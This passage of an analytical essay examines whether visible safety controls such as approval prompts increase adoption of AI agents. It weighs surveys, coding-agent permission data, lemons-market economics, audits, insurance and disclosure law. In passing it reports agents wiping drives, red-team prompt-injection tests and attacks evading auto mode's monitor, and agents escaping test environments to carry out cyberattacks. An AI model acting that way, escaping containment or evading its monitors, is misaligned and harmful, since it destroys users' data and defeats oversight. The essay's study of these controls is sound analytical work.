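Research firms with less to gain from the answers report similar caution. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of people surveyed in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable letting an agent buy and pay alone, even if they could set spending limits in advance. This visible control evidently did not reassure most people, but the published figure has no comparison with an agent that lacks limits, so it does not show how much the limits helped. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* reports that in an Ipsos survey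 of 1,500 American adults in February 2026, 27% of those born between 1997 and 2012 would let an agent choose and buy a product without their approval.

People mention approval much less often when nobody suggests it to them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), 289 American adults each considered nine everyday tasks, such as booking travel or managing money. Those who wanted AI to do at least a little of a task then described in their own words how it should work. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept approval, an override or the final say for the person, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The 8.8% probably understates the wish for control, because two-thirds of the answers asked the AI to help or suggest, which usually leaves the person in charge. Still, a questionnaire that lists approval as an option overstates how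 readily people think of it.

Fewer people shop through AI agents than say they are open to it. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports from the Radial surveys that 58% were open to ordering through an AI assistant and 6% had done it. Worry about safety may explain part of the gap, but so may a lack of shops that accept such orders or a lack of need. By contrast, many programmers, who use agents far more, give them more freedom than the surveys would suggest.

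### What programmers do with their settings

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either run it in the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

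Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule had given the agent near-total freedom; otherwise, about half had.

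The headline figures are easy to overinterpret. The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, not of people. If 10% of users always started with the checks off, and ran on average three times as many sessions as other users, they would account for 25% of all sessions. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check.

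*Let the Agent Do It?*, an independent survey of software practitioners, found that 47.7% of the 107 people who answered its questions on permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Only 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. That fits reasonably well with Anthropic's figures, in which 38% of users had never switched prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command. The survey answers about reading carefully are more doubtful, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught. The survey's respondents also volunteered through professional contacts and online forums, so they may care more about permissions than most programmers do.

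Turning prompts off is not always careless. In the same survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees paid less attention to prompts there because they relied on the sandbox, a background control, instead. Anthropic's figures do not separate these users from people who turned off their only protection.

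### How habits change with experience

People also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users of Claude Code let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%.

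Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Interrupting is still a form of control. It works well when a programming task goes in the wrong direction, but it is much less useful when the agent is sending an email or making a payment.

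These figures compare beginners with people who stayed for hundreds of sessions. People who tried the agent, disliked it and left are missing from the second group, so those who remained may have been more trusting from the start. They may also have had easier tasks.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 42.4% in the tenth where they had the most. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. The title points to habituation as the cause, but the agents may also have started writing better code. To test this, the researchers looked separately at 108 people who had reviewed at least two agents' work. If only one agent had improved, approval should have risen more for that agent. This check cannot rule out that all the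 agents improved together, in which case reviewers were right to approve more often.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and interviewees described clicking through repeated prompts. Some of the change is therefore habituation, though nobody has measured how much. Good performance can also weaken checking because, as Wharton Human-AI Research notes, people gain less from checking an agent as it becomes more accurate.

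### First-time users

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for the first time. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can run commands, change files and send messages. The students completed five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

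The students' average rating was 4.65 for emailing a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks, such as finding a payment deadline or planning a schedule. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 named this as a risk. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Choosing the right version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes than the email but did not produce the same reaction. For that task, the agent only identified the file, and the students could check it before doing anything.

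None of the students ruled out using OpenClaw afterwards. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Blackbox's respondents reacted similarly when asked to imagine that an agent had booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Only 14% would stop using the agent, while 55% would keep it for tasks that don't involve money. In both cases, a missing control or a bad experience seems to limit which tasks people delegate more than it stops them from using the agent. But these are stated intentions, and no student saw a version of OpenClaw that asked before sending, so the study cannot show how many more emails they would have delegated if it had asked.

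*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how ten people's comfort with delegating to an agent changed over two days. They used the agent to schedule a seminar by emailing four speakers, who were played by an AI model. The agent proposed plans, asked for approval and stopped when it met a situation its rules did not cover. Average comfort with letting it draft and send emails by itself rose from about 3 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Comfort did not clearly increase for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something, which depend more on the user's own judgement.

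One participant said that, because the agent flagged problems, she now skimmed its other features and trusted it not to do something random. In a separate test, the flagging component was correct on about 93% of 100 scenarios. That is good, but a user who stops checking also relies on it when it is wrong. No email in the study reached a real person, and there was no comparison group, so the added comfort may have come from the flags, from practice, or from the agent learning the user's style.

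### Comparing popular agents

Another approach is to compare agents that have different controls and see which ones people choose. OpenClaw has attracted more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, since its launch in late 2025. Yet in the students' sessions, it sent an email without a preview and created a file that several of them had not expected. The researchers had set up that installation, so another user's copy may ask for approval more often. Stars are also only bookmarks, so they show that programmers were interested, but not that they installed the agent, kept it or trusted it with their email.

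Meta's Muse, a personal agent, has a more meaningful count. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. That figure doesn't show how many tasks they later gave Muse. Meta can also promote Muse to the huge number of people who already use its apps, so it might have reached 10 million with either more or fewer visible controls.

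OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that OpenAI launched it in September for its more expensive subscriptions and opened it to people paying $20 a month on 2 December. If Dots had fewer users than Muse that autumn, its price and limited launch would be more obvious reasons than its approval steps.

Coding agents allow a closer comparison because they do similar work for similar people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists the controls that each one applies by default. The first two columns describe each agent's own file tools. The last column counts public reports of misused files between February 2024 and March 2026, including flaws that had not yet caused harm.

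| Agent | Editing files in the project | Using files outside it | Sandbox for commands | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Off unless the user turns it on | 97 |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks writing | On, but the user can run a failed command outside it | 61 |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but the user can run a failed command outside it | 37 |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks | Off unless the user turns it on | 32 |
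| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Blocks | Off unless the user turns it on | 28 |

The entry for Claude Code describes manual approval, its default before auto mode. Cursor, which let the agent edit files anywhere without asking, and Claude Code, which asked for each edit, both gained large numbers of users. This suggests that an agent for programmers can succeed with either approach, but it doesn't show which approach attracts more people. The products also differ in price, model quality, advertising and the other software they work with. Any of these could matter more than an approval prompt, and five products are far too few to separate their effects.

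The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. A popular agent has more users who can run into problems, and most of the reports came from GitHub, where some companies invite the public to report faults. Publicised failures have not stopped these products from growing as a group. The reports include agents that wiped whole drives and deleted home directories, yet Anthropic says that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025 and that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with their agent.

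### Do auto mode users get more done?

According to Anthropic, auto mode users on its team and company plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). But until August, users or their companies had to choose to turn auto mode on, and those who did may already have worked more with agents.

Suppose heavy users ship 20 pull requests a month and light users 10, whichever mode they use. If half of auto mode users but only a fifth of the others are heavy users, the averages are 15 and 12. Auto mode users then ship 25% more, even though the mode has no effect on their output.

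Auto mode probably has some effect. Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and an agent that does not wait for answers can finish more work while its user is away. But the number of pull requests does not measure their value, and an agent working overnight can produce many small ones.

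The August change of default could provide better evidence, because company plans kept the old default longer than individual and team plans did. If output rose on the individual and team plans but not on the company plans while the defaults differed, the mode would be a more likely cause than the kind of person who chose it. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the two groups do different work. Anthropic could have avoided that problem by switching a random half of its users first.

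### What company buyers need

A company that buys an agent has to consider people other than the user. According to Vorwerck's account of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers there hated approving commands one by one, but the company thought skipping the checks entirely was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One engineer, Kai Zhou, therefore started building a substitute in which a small AI model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He abandoned it when auto mode came out.

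Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Evan Magnussen, who manages its engineering platform, said the company could do this with confidence because it recorded what its agents did and had fairly standard ways of working. The records are a visible control for him but not for most of the staff. He and Zhou both kept a human check on actions that reach other people, such as sending a message. The students had wanted the same for email.

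Anthropic chose these companies because they were satisfied customers, so their stories are not evidence of how many others refused to buy. The rollout of auto mode is somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic kept the mode optional for company plans at first to give administrators time to review it. Administrators can also turn the mode off or choose a default for all staff. Anthropic evidently expected companies to want a say before a control changed.

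For a buyer like this, a control can be a condition of approval. If the security team rejects an agent, none of the 550 employees can use it, even those who want to. A log or an off switch could therefore raise adoption a good deal even if no employee ever looks at it.

### Whose decision a control could change

The adoption rule also shows why a control may persuade some people and only slow others down. In the earlier example of a $20 task with a possible $1,000 loss, people accept if they put the chance of harm below 1.8%. Suppose an approval prompt lowers everyone's estimate by a third and adds $1 of effort. People now accept if their new estimate is below 1.7%, which means their original estimate was below about 2.5%.

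The prompt therefore changes the decision only for people whose initial estimate was between 1.8% and 2.5%. Someone who thought the chance was 10% now thinks it is 6.7% and still declines. Someone who thought it was 0.5% would have accepted anyway, and now spends an extra dollar's worth of effort on every task. That could be a reason to stop using the agent for tasks worth only $3.

Regular users are mostly in this last group, because they have already decided that the agent is worth using. Their habit of switching prompts off is consistent with this but does not prove it. New and wary users are more likely to be near the dividing line, as were shoppers new to a shop in Özpolat's trial of trust seals. Among them, a control would persuade moderately worried users more than very worried ones, whose beliefs would have to change much more.

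### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly varied a visible control in an agent on the market and measured how many people used the agent. The closest is probably *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an online experiment in which 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three for a cash bonus averaging $4.50. Each person played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help each time. An "advisor" proposed a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A "coach" commented on the player's own move. A "delegate" made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. The same AI model powered all three, and players could always act without it.

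| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI for at least one proposal | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |
| Share of proposals made with the AI | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Would choose this kind of help next time | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |

The remaining 21.4% would choose no AI at all. More than twice as many people preferred the advisor as preferred the delegate, but use of the advisor was only about seven percentage points higher. The margin of error on that difference is roughly eight points either way, so it could be chance. The two results are compatible, because people who only slightly prefer control would still pick the advisor when allowed one answer. But a company that relied on the preference question would expect a much larger gain in use than occurred.

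The veto did not make players better off, either. Only groups with the delegate earned more than players without AI, and that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players who changed the advisor's offers usually made them more cautious. The time limit may have reduced use of the advisor, since players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took more than ten of them. Zhu and colleagues also did not tell players how well the AI performed. The game had no risk comparable to a misdirected email, so it tested the appeal of control more than that of safety.

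*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) studied 72 people using an AI shopping assistant in a laboratory. For some tasks the assistant only made recommendations, and for others it filled the cart or applied coupons itself, with an option to undo. People finished faster when it acted for them, but trusted it less and corrected it more often. Previewing each action with a short reason reduced the loss of trust but did not reliably reduce corrections. Everyone had to use the assistant, so the study could not measure whether a preview would lead more people to choose it. Yan's experiment on approval rules could not measure adoption either, because it only asked people how willing they would be to use an agent.

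A trial that could settle the question would take new users of an agent that handles email and purchases and assign them at random to one of three versions:

| Version | Automatic check on every action | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Nothing about safety |
| B | Yes | A notice that describes the check |
| C | Yes | The notice, and an approval prompt before the agent sends or pays |

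Versions A and B would be equally safe for the same task, so any difference in adoption between them would come from reassurance alone. The difference between B and C would show the effect of asking for approval, including the effort it takes. Everyone would have the automatic check, so nobody would lose protection.

The company would need to record whether people give the agent a first task, whether they still use it some months later, and what kinds of task they give it. Prompts might lead more people to try the agent but fewer to keep using it, which a two-week trial would miss. The company should also compare users by the version they first received, even if they later change their settings. Otherwise careful and careless users would again sort themselves into different groups, as they do in Anthropic's figures.

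Researchers would need to count harm separately. Reviewers who do not know which version a user had could examine a sample of emails and payments and mark those the user had not wanted. Reports from users would not be enough, because people with approval prompts might notice and report more mistakes, or feel responsible for them and report fewer.

Suppose 60% of new users of version A hand over a task in the first month. Detecting a rise to 62% would take about 9,300 people in each group, or 28,000 across all three. That is less than 0.3% of the people who reportedly set up Muse accounts in six weeks. A trial of that size could also detect a fall in the share of people harmed from 0.3% to 0.1%. But if the automatic check had already cut that share to 0.1%, detecting a further fall to 0.08% would take about 350,000 people per group.

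Before the assignment, researchers could use a short questionnaire to ask people whether they had used an agent before and how worried they were about it. They could then test whether the notice mainly persuades new and wary users. For business customers, they would have to assign whole companies rather than individual employees, because administrators choose the settings and colleagues influence one another. That would take hundreds of companies, and each would have to agree to have the controls its staff see chosen at random.

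## What companies earn from visible and unseen safety

A company could use a trial like this to measure how many users a visible control brings in. To set a budget, it also needs to know what it would earn by spending the same money on background controls, which most users never notice. It would often earn less, because users who can't see the extra safety have no reason to choose the product for it. Economists first worked out this problem for used cars, whose buyers can't easily judge quality.

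### Why buyers pay for what they can see

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), describes a market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an equal chance of getting either kind will offer $2,000, so the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers then notice that only bad cars are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

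Anderson took the argument from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which shows how trade can stop altogether. Suppose that owners' values for their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at $1,000 or less. These are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers who can't tell the cars apart won't pay $1,000. The same happens at any other price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

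Anderson used this to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Anderson and Moore wrote in a later survey that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for strengthening their code.

The market for AI agents has not collapsed, because users can judge some of what an agent does, such as whether it booked the right flight. They cannot see how likely it is to leak their email, so the lemons argument predicts that companies will improve what users can judge and spend too little on the rest. Akerlof adds that when buyers judge a group of products together, the group gets most of the reward for one seller's quality. A company that makes its agent safer may therefore make people a little more willing to trust any agent, including its rivals'.

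The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, while sellers of security may be as ignorant as their customers. Agent developers seem to fall in between. Anthropic had measured how often auto mode missed dangerous actions, which its users could not have done, but outsiders who tested it with vague requests found far higher miss rates. If developers do not know their own p, the true chance of harm, honesty alone will not inform buyers, because someone also has to measure p.

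### Two ways to spend $500,000

Suppose a company has one million users, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $200 because of the company's agent. The company can spend $500,000 on one of two features. A visible feature would attract 100,000 new users, who bring in a margin of $10 each, but would not make anyone safer. An unseen feature would cut the chance of the loss to 0.5% without attracting anyone.

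The visible feature earns $1,000,000 and pays for itself. The unseen one prevents

1,000,000 × (0.01 − 0.005) × $200 = $1,000,000

of harm a year, also twice its cost. But the users get that benefit, and the company gains only to the extent that it would otherwise have paid for the harm, through refunds, damages or lost business. It therefore profits only if it bears more than half of the losses.

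The new users can also suffer losses, which total $200,000 a year at the old 1% rate. The comparison then looks like this:

| Share of users' losses that the company bears | Company's profit from the visible feature | Company's profit from the unseen feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | −$500,000 |
| 25% | $450,000 | −$250,000 |
| 50% | $400,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $300,000 | $500,000 |

If a company bears more than about 83% of the losses and can afford only one feature, it will choose the unseen one. The visible feature can still be worthwhile, because the new users may get far more from the agent than the $2 a year they each expect to lose.

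The unseen feature is worth $1 a year to each existing user, but users can't check that it works. If the company could prove that the feature worked, it could charge up to $1 more a year and recover its costs from the price.

Even well-informed buyers would not pay for all of an agent's safety, because some of the harm falls on other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon. Similarly, a person whose agent sends a client's records to a stranger may lose much less than the client.

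### When a signal tells buyers something

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when buyers can learn about hidden quality from something a seller chooses to display. In his example, employers can see workers' education but not whether they produce 1 unit or 2. They pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching a level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones half as much.

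Workers who get the required education earn 1 more. If employers set the level at 1.5, reaching it costs productive workers 0.75 and the others 1.5, so only the productive workers get it. Any level between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. Below 1, everyone gets the education, and above 2, nobody does.

For companies that sell agents, let G be the gain from being believed safe. A signal separates safe companies from unsafe ones only if

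cost to a safe company < G < cost to an unsafe company.

A badge that requires little more than a fee can't distinguish safe companies from unsafe ones, because the fee is the same for everyone. Edelman's results for TRUSTe fit this prediction. A strict audit could distinguish them if an unsafe company had to rebuild its agent to qualify, and the rebuilt agent would be safer anyway. An even stricter audit would be no better at distinguishing them. In Spence's example, employers learn no more from an education level of 1.9 than from a level of 1.1, but the higher level costs productive workers more.

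Approval prompts are also a poor signal of an agent's safety, because they cost about as much to build for a reckless agent as for a careful one. A reckless agent would ask permission for alarming actions more often, and attentive users might notice, but most users approve nearly everything.

A promise to refund losses works better because its cost depends directly on p. If the promise brought in 150,000 new users, worth $1,500,000 in margin, a company would have 1,150,000 users in all. Refunds would then cost $1,150,000 a year at a 0.5% loss rate and $2,300,000 at a 1% rate, so only the safer company would gain by making the promise. In practice, some users would claim refunds for their own mistakes. Others would never notice that an agent had leaked their data, so the promise suits money lost in a purchase better than harm to privacy.

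Published safety tests can also help distinguish safe companies from unsafe ones, because publishing a bad result is worse for a company than publishing a good one. But an unsafe company can avoid this harm if it can choose the test, repeat it until it likes the result, or withhold the result.

### What developers publish

Buyers could treat a company's silence about safety as a bad sign only if silence were unusual. According to Staufer and colleagues, the developers of 25 of the 30 agents in their index disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The researchers found evidence of third-party testing for only three agents: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Nine agents had published scores for capability, which is easier to sell than safety. Since almost everyone was silent about safety, an unsafe company lost little by staying silent too.

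In the corporate market, developers can earn money from some safety work that users don't see, because customers ask for documents about it before they buy. For 25 of the 30 agents, developers documented some formal business standard, such as SOC 2, a widely used audit of how a company handles data. These standards cover little of how an agent behaves. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, reported that a named firm had tested its Breeze agents by trying to break into them, but it gave neither the method nor the results.

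Staufer and colleagues suggest that this selective reporting is a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad principles but withhold the evidence needed to assess risk. Their data stop at the end of 2025, and some developers have since published more. Disclosure is a poor measure of safety. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, but it was one of eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns. An agent with no such record may not have been checked for faults.

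### A test that named a rival

Anthropic commissioned and published the test in which some prompt injections succeeded against Codex but none succeeded against Claude in auto mode. Few companies advertise a background control by naming a competitor that did worse. The test let buyers compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection, which neither product shows on screen.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attack scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. The repetition makes the result look more precise than it is. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would mean a true success rate below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are similar, and if each scenario counts only once, the rate could be as high as 4%. The 42 successful attacks on Codex could have come from as few as five scenarios.

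Both agents used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs, so the test did not cover the protections in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic noted this and added that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before publication. Tuning the attacks on an older Claude model may have made them more effective against other Claude models, or less effective if Anthropic had since fixed the weaknesses they relied on.

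Selective publication is harder to correct for. Anthropic paid for the test, and a company that lost such a comparison would have little reason to publish it, so published comparisons are likely to favour whoever paid for them. OpenAI could publish its own test, and a buyer could learn a good deal from the two even if both were biased, particularly if both labs released their scenarios.

Anthropic also stopped charging Claude Code users on its individual and team plans for the extra computing that auto mode's check uses. It was willing to pay for this background control because it replaced prompts that users disliked and let the agent work for longer. In the adoption rule, the check lowered both c and p. The lemons argument applies less to such controls because users notice the convenience even if they cannot judge the safety.

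### Who pays when an agent does harm

Most background controls save users no effort, so a company's reason to build them depends on how much of the users' losses it bears. Anderson gives the example of cash-machine fraud. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security. Other differences between the countries could also explain this, but it fits the example above, in which the company protects users once it bears their losses.

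Someone who disputes an agent's payment needs a record of what the agent did. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave users a detailed log of actions, while 12 offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. If the law left the burden of proof with users, many could not meet it.

It may also be unclear who is at fault, so HubSpot, OpenAI and the business customer can each blame the other two. HubSpot chooses the model inside a Breeze agent and buys it from OpenAI, while the customer decides what the agent does and whether it needs approval.

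An approval prompt can make this worse for the user, because the company can reply that the user clicked "Allow". If the company in the example expected to bear 60% of losses, the unseen feature would earn it $100,000. If a new prompt cut that share to 40%, the feature would lose $100,000, and the company would no longer build it. Adding a visible control could therefore lead a company to weaken its background ones. The evidence here does not show that developers add prompts for this reason, though Anderson thought that a desire to "dump risk" was among the main forces behind the design of security systems.

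*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) counts more than a dozen private suits against OpenAI over alleged harms. The rulings could establish how far a developer is liable for what its chatbot says. For an agent's actions, courts would also have to consider what the user authorised.

Making companies pay for every loss would also have drawbacks. Companies might withdraw useful agents or charge careful users for the losses of careless ones, and users would have less reason to check what agents do. That last drawback looks small for coding agents, since Anthropic's testers caught only 14% of dangerous commands when they were responsible for checking them.

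### Insurance

Insurance could turn a small chance of a large loss into a regular premium that depends on safety. In the example, a full-cover policy would cost at least $2 per user a year at a 1% chance of loss and $1 at 0.5%. If insurers could tell these two risks apart, building the unseen feature would save the company $1,000,000 in premiums, which would make the choice easy.

Insurers are currently mostly backing away from covering AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers have not checked whether they are still covered. Other policies do not mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply insurers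 with evidence about AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

A business that loses its insurance cover bears more of its own losses, so it has more reason to demand a safe agent. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to the safest and least safe agents, and it doesn't help the buyer tell them apart.

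Akerlof's argument helps explain why insurers hesitate. He used it to explain why people over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. When the price rises, the healthiest applicants drop out first, which makes the remaining group more expensive to insure. Similarly, if insurers charged every business the same price, those that know their agents are risky would be the most eager to buy.

Many losses may also occur at once. Anderson and Moore note that whether insurance against cyberattacks is viable depends largely on whether the attacks hit many customers at the same time. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one flaw in a model could lead thousands of businesses to file claims in the same week.

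An insurer can monitor the agents it covers. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a startup in San Francisco, has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk. Harbor pays if its controls fail, so it earns money from safety that its customers cannot see. But $10 million would not cover much of the losses if many customers shared a flaw, and Harbor has yet to show that it can price the risk.

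### Audits and who pays for them

An outside auditor can judge what a user cannot, if the auditor has a reason to be strict. Anderson compares two schemes for evaluating secure computer systems. Under the American "Orange Book", the government tested products it intended to use itself. Under later European rules, which the international Common Criteria copied, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory to do the testing, so vendors could look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Licences were supposed to keep the laboratories honest, but Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. Anderson and Moore report that some schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than products chosen at random, much as Edelman found with TRUSTe.

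The same question applies to AIUC-1 and a new Illinois law. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the state will be the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If developers can choose their auditors, they may look for lenient ones.

A developer has less room to do this when it cannot prepare for the test. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British safety company, shared attacks that got past auto mode, and then tested the improved version on a second set that Anthropic never saw. In that second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. An auditor could require a secret test set for every certificate.

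Agents also change after an audit. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a record for each agent a bank uses. Lead author Mike Hsu formerly ran the agency that supervises America's national banks. The record states how independently the agent works, where it works, what it may do and what contains it. A new model, tool or permission can cancel the record or force a partial retest. The bank asserts the claims in the record, then tests them, and then an independent assessor repeats the tests.

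Under the proposal, a bank that claims people supervise its agent would fail if its logs showed that those people approved requests by reflex, so it would get no credit for a prompt that nobody reads. The proposal is a working draft without results, and its first level relies on self-declaration, which worked badly for app privacy labels. Regulators would also put little pressure on banks to take its tests for now, because April 2026 guidance from the US banking agencies excluded agents from their rules on managing model risk.

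### Reporting incidents

Reports of real failures would give buyers a better estimate of p than any badge does. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours, and a similar Illinois law will take effect at the same time.

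These laws cover severe harm from the most powerful models, so incidents reported under them will not include emails sent to the wrong person. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. A developer might expect to lose more than that in business by reporting an embarrassing incident, although hiding one that later came out could cost it far more.

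Compulsory reporting can still fix a problem with voluntary reporting, which is that honest companies attract more trouble than silent ones. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Both companies are now under federal investigation. The disclosures may not have caused the investigation, but other developers could conclude that silence is safer. Requiring every company to report would remove the advantage of staying silent.

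Like the public reports of misused files, incident counts would mean little unless buyers also knew how much people use each agent.

### Laws against false claims of safety

US consumer protection law bans unfair and deceptive business practices, so a company that exaggerates its safety can face a penalty even if no customer can prove a loss. The Federal Trade Commission used this law against TRUSTe. It is also investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves.

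Two weeks later the Commission demanded documents from both companies. Citing a person familiar with the inquiry, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. These documents could let investigators compare what each company told the public about its safety with what it knew. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and it is possible that neither company misled anyone. Axios reported later in October that Anthropic had warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

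States are making similar arguments. Tech Policy Press reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for different ages lead the industry. The complaints concern a chatbot's conversations, but the same legal theory would cover an agent whose advertised approval step did not work as described.

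Deception law works best against specific claims such as "we block 89% of dangerous commands", because a vague claim like "we take safety seriously" can hardly be false. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a company to publish less, which would leave buyers with even less information. Misleading omissions can also break the law, but they are harder to prove than a false number. The reporting laws complement the deception laws by requiring companies to make statements, which they can then be punished for if the statements are false.

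### The case for visible controls

A company can build both features, although the worked example treats them as alternatives. If it builds the visible one first, it has 1.1 million users, and the unseen one prevents $1,100,000 of harm at the same cost. The unseen feature then covers its cost if the company bears about 45% of losses, instead of 50%. The visible feature's profit of up to $500,000 could also cover the whole cost of the unseen one, but the company doesn't have to spend it that way.

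A company that shows users a safety control also makes a promise that outsiders can check. Because Anthropic had put a setting named "Needs approval" on the screen in Claude, Michael and Roesner could show that the setting sometimes approved actions itself. If the control had run in the background and Anthropic had promised nothing, outsiders would have had nothing to check it against. A public promise also makes it harder for a company to remove a control quietly when money is short.

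Visible controls can teach buyers what to ask for. In an experiment by Tsai and colleagues, shoppers paid about 60 cents more for privacy once they could see a rating. "Not secure" warnings and the prompts in Windows Vista pressured website operators and software developers into making changes that users never saw.

Spence confined his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, such as job applicants, and noted that prominent sellers face other costs if their signals prove false. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell to the same customers every month, so a serious failure could cost them years of income. They sometimes give up revenue for safety. In September, OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

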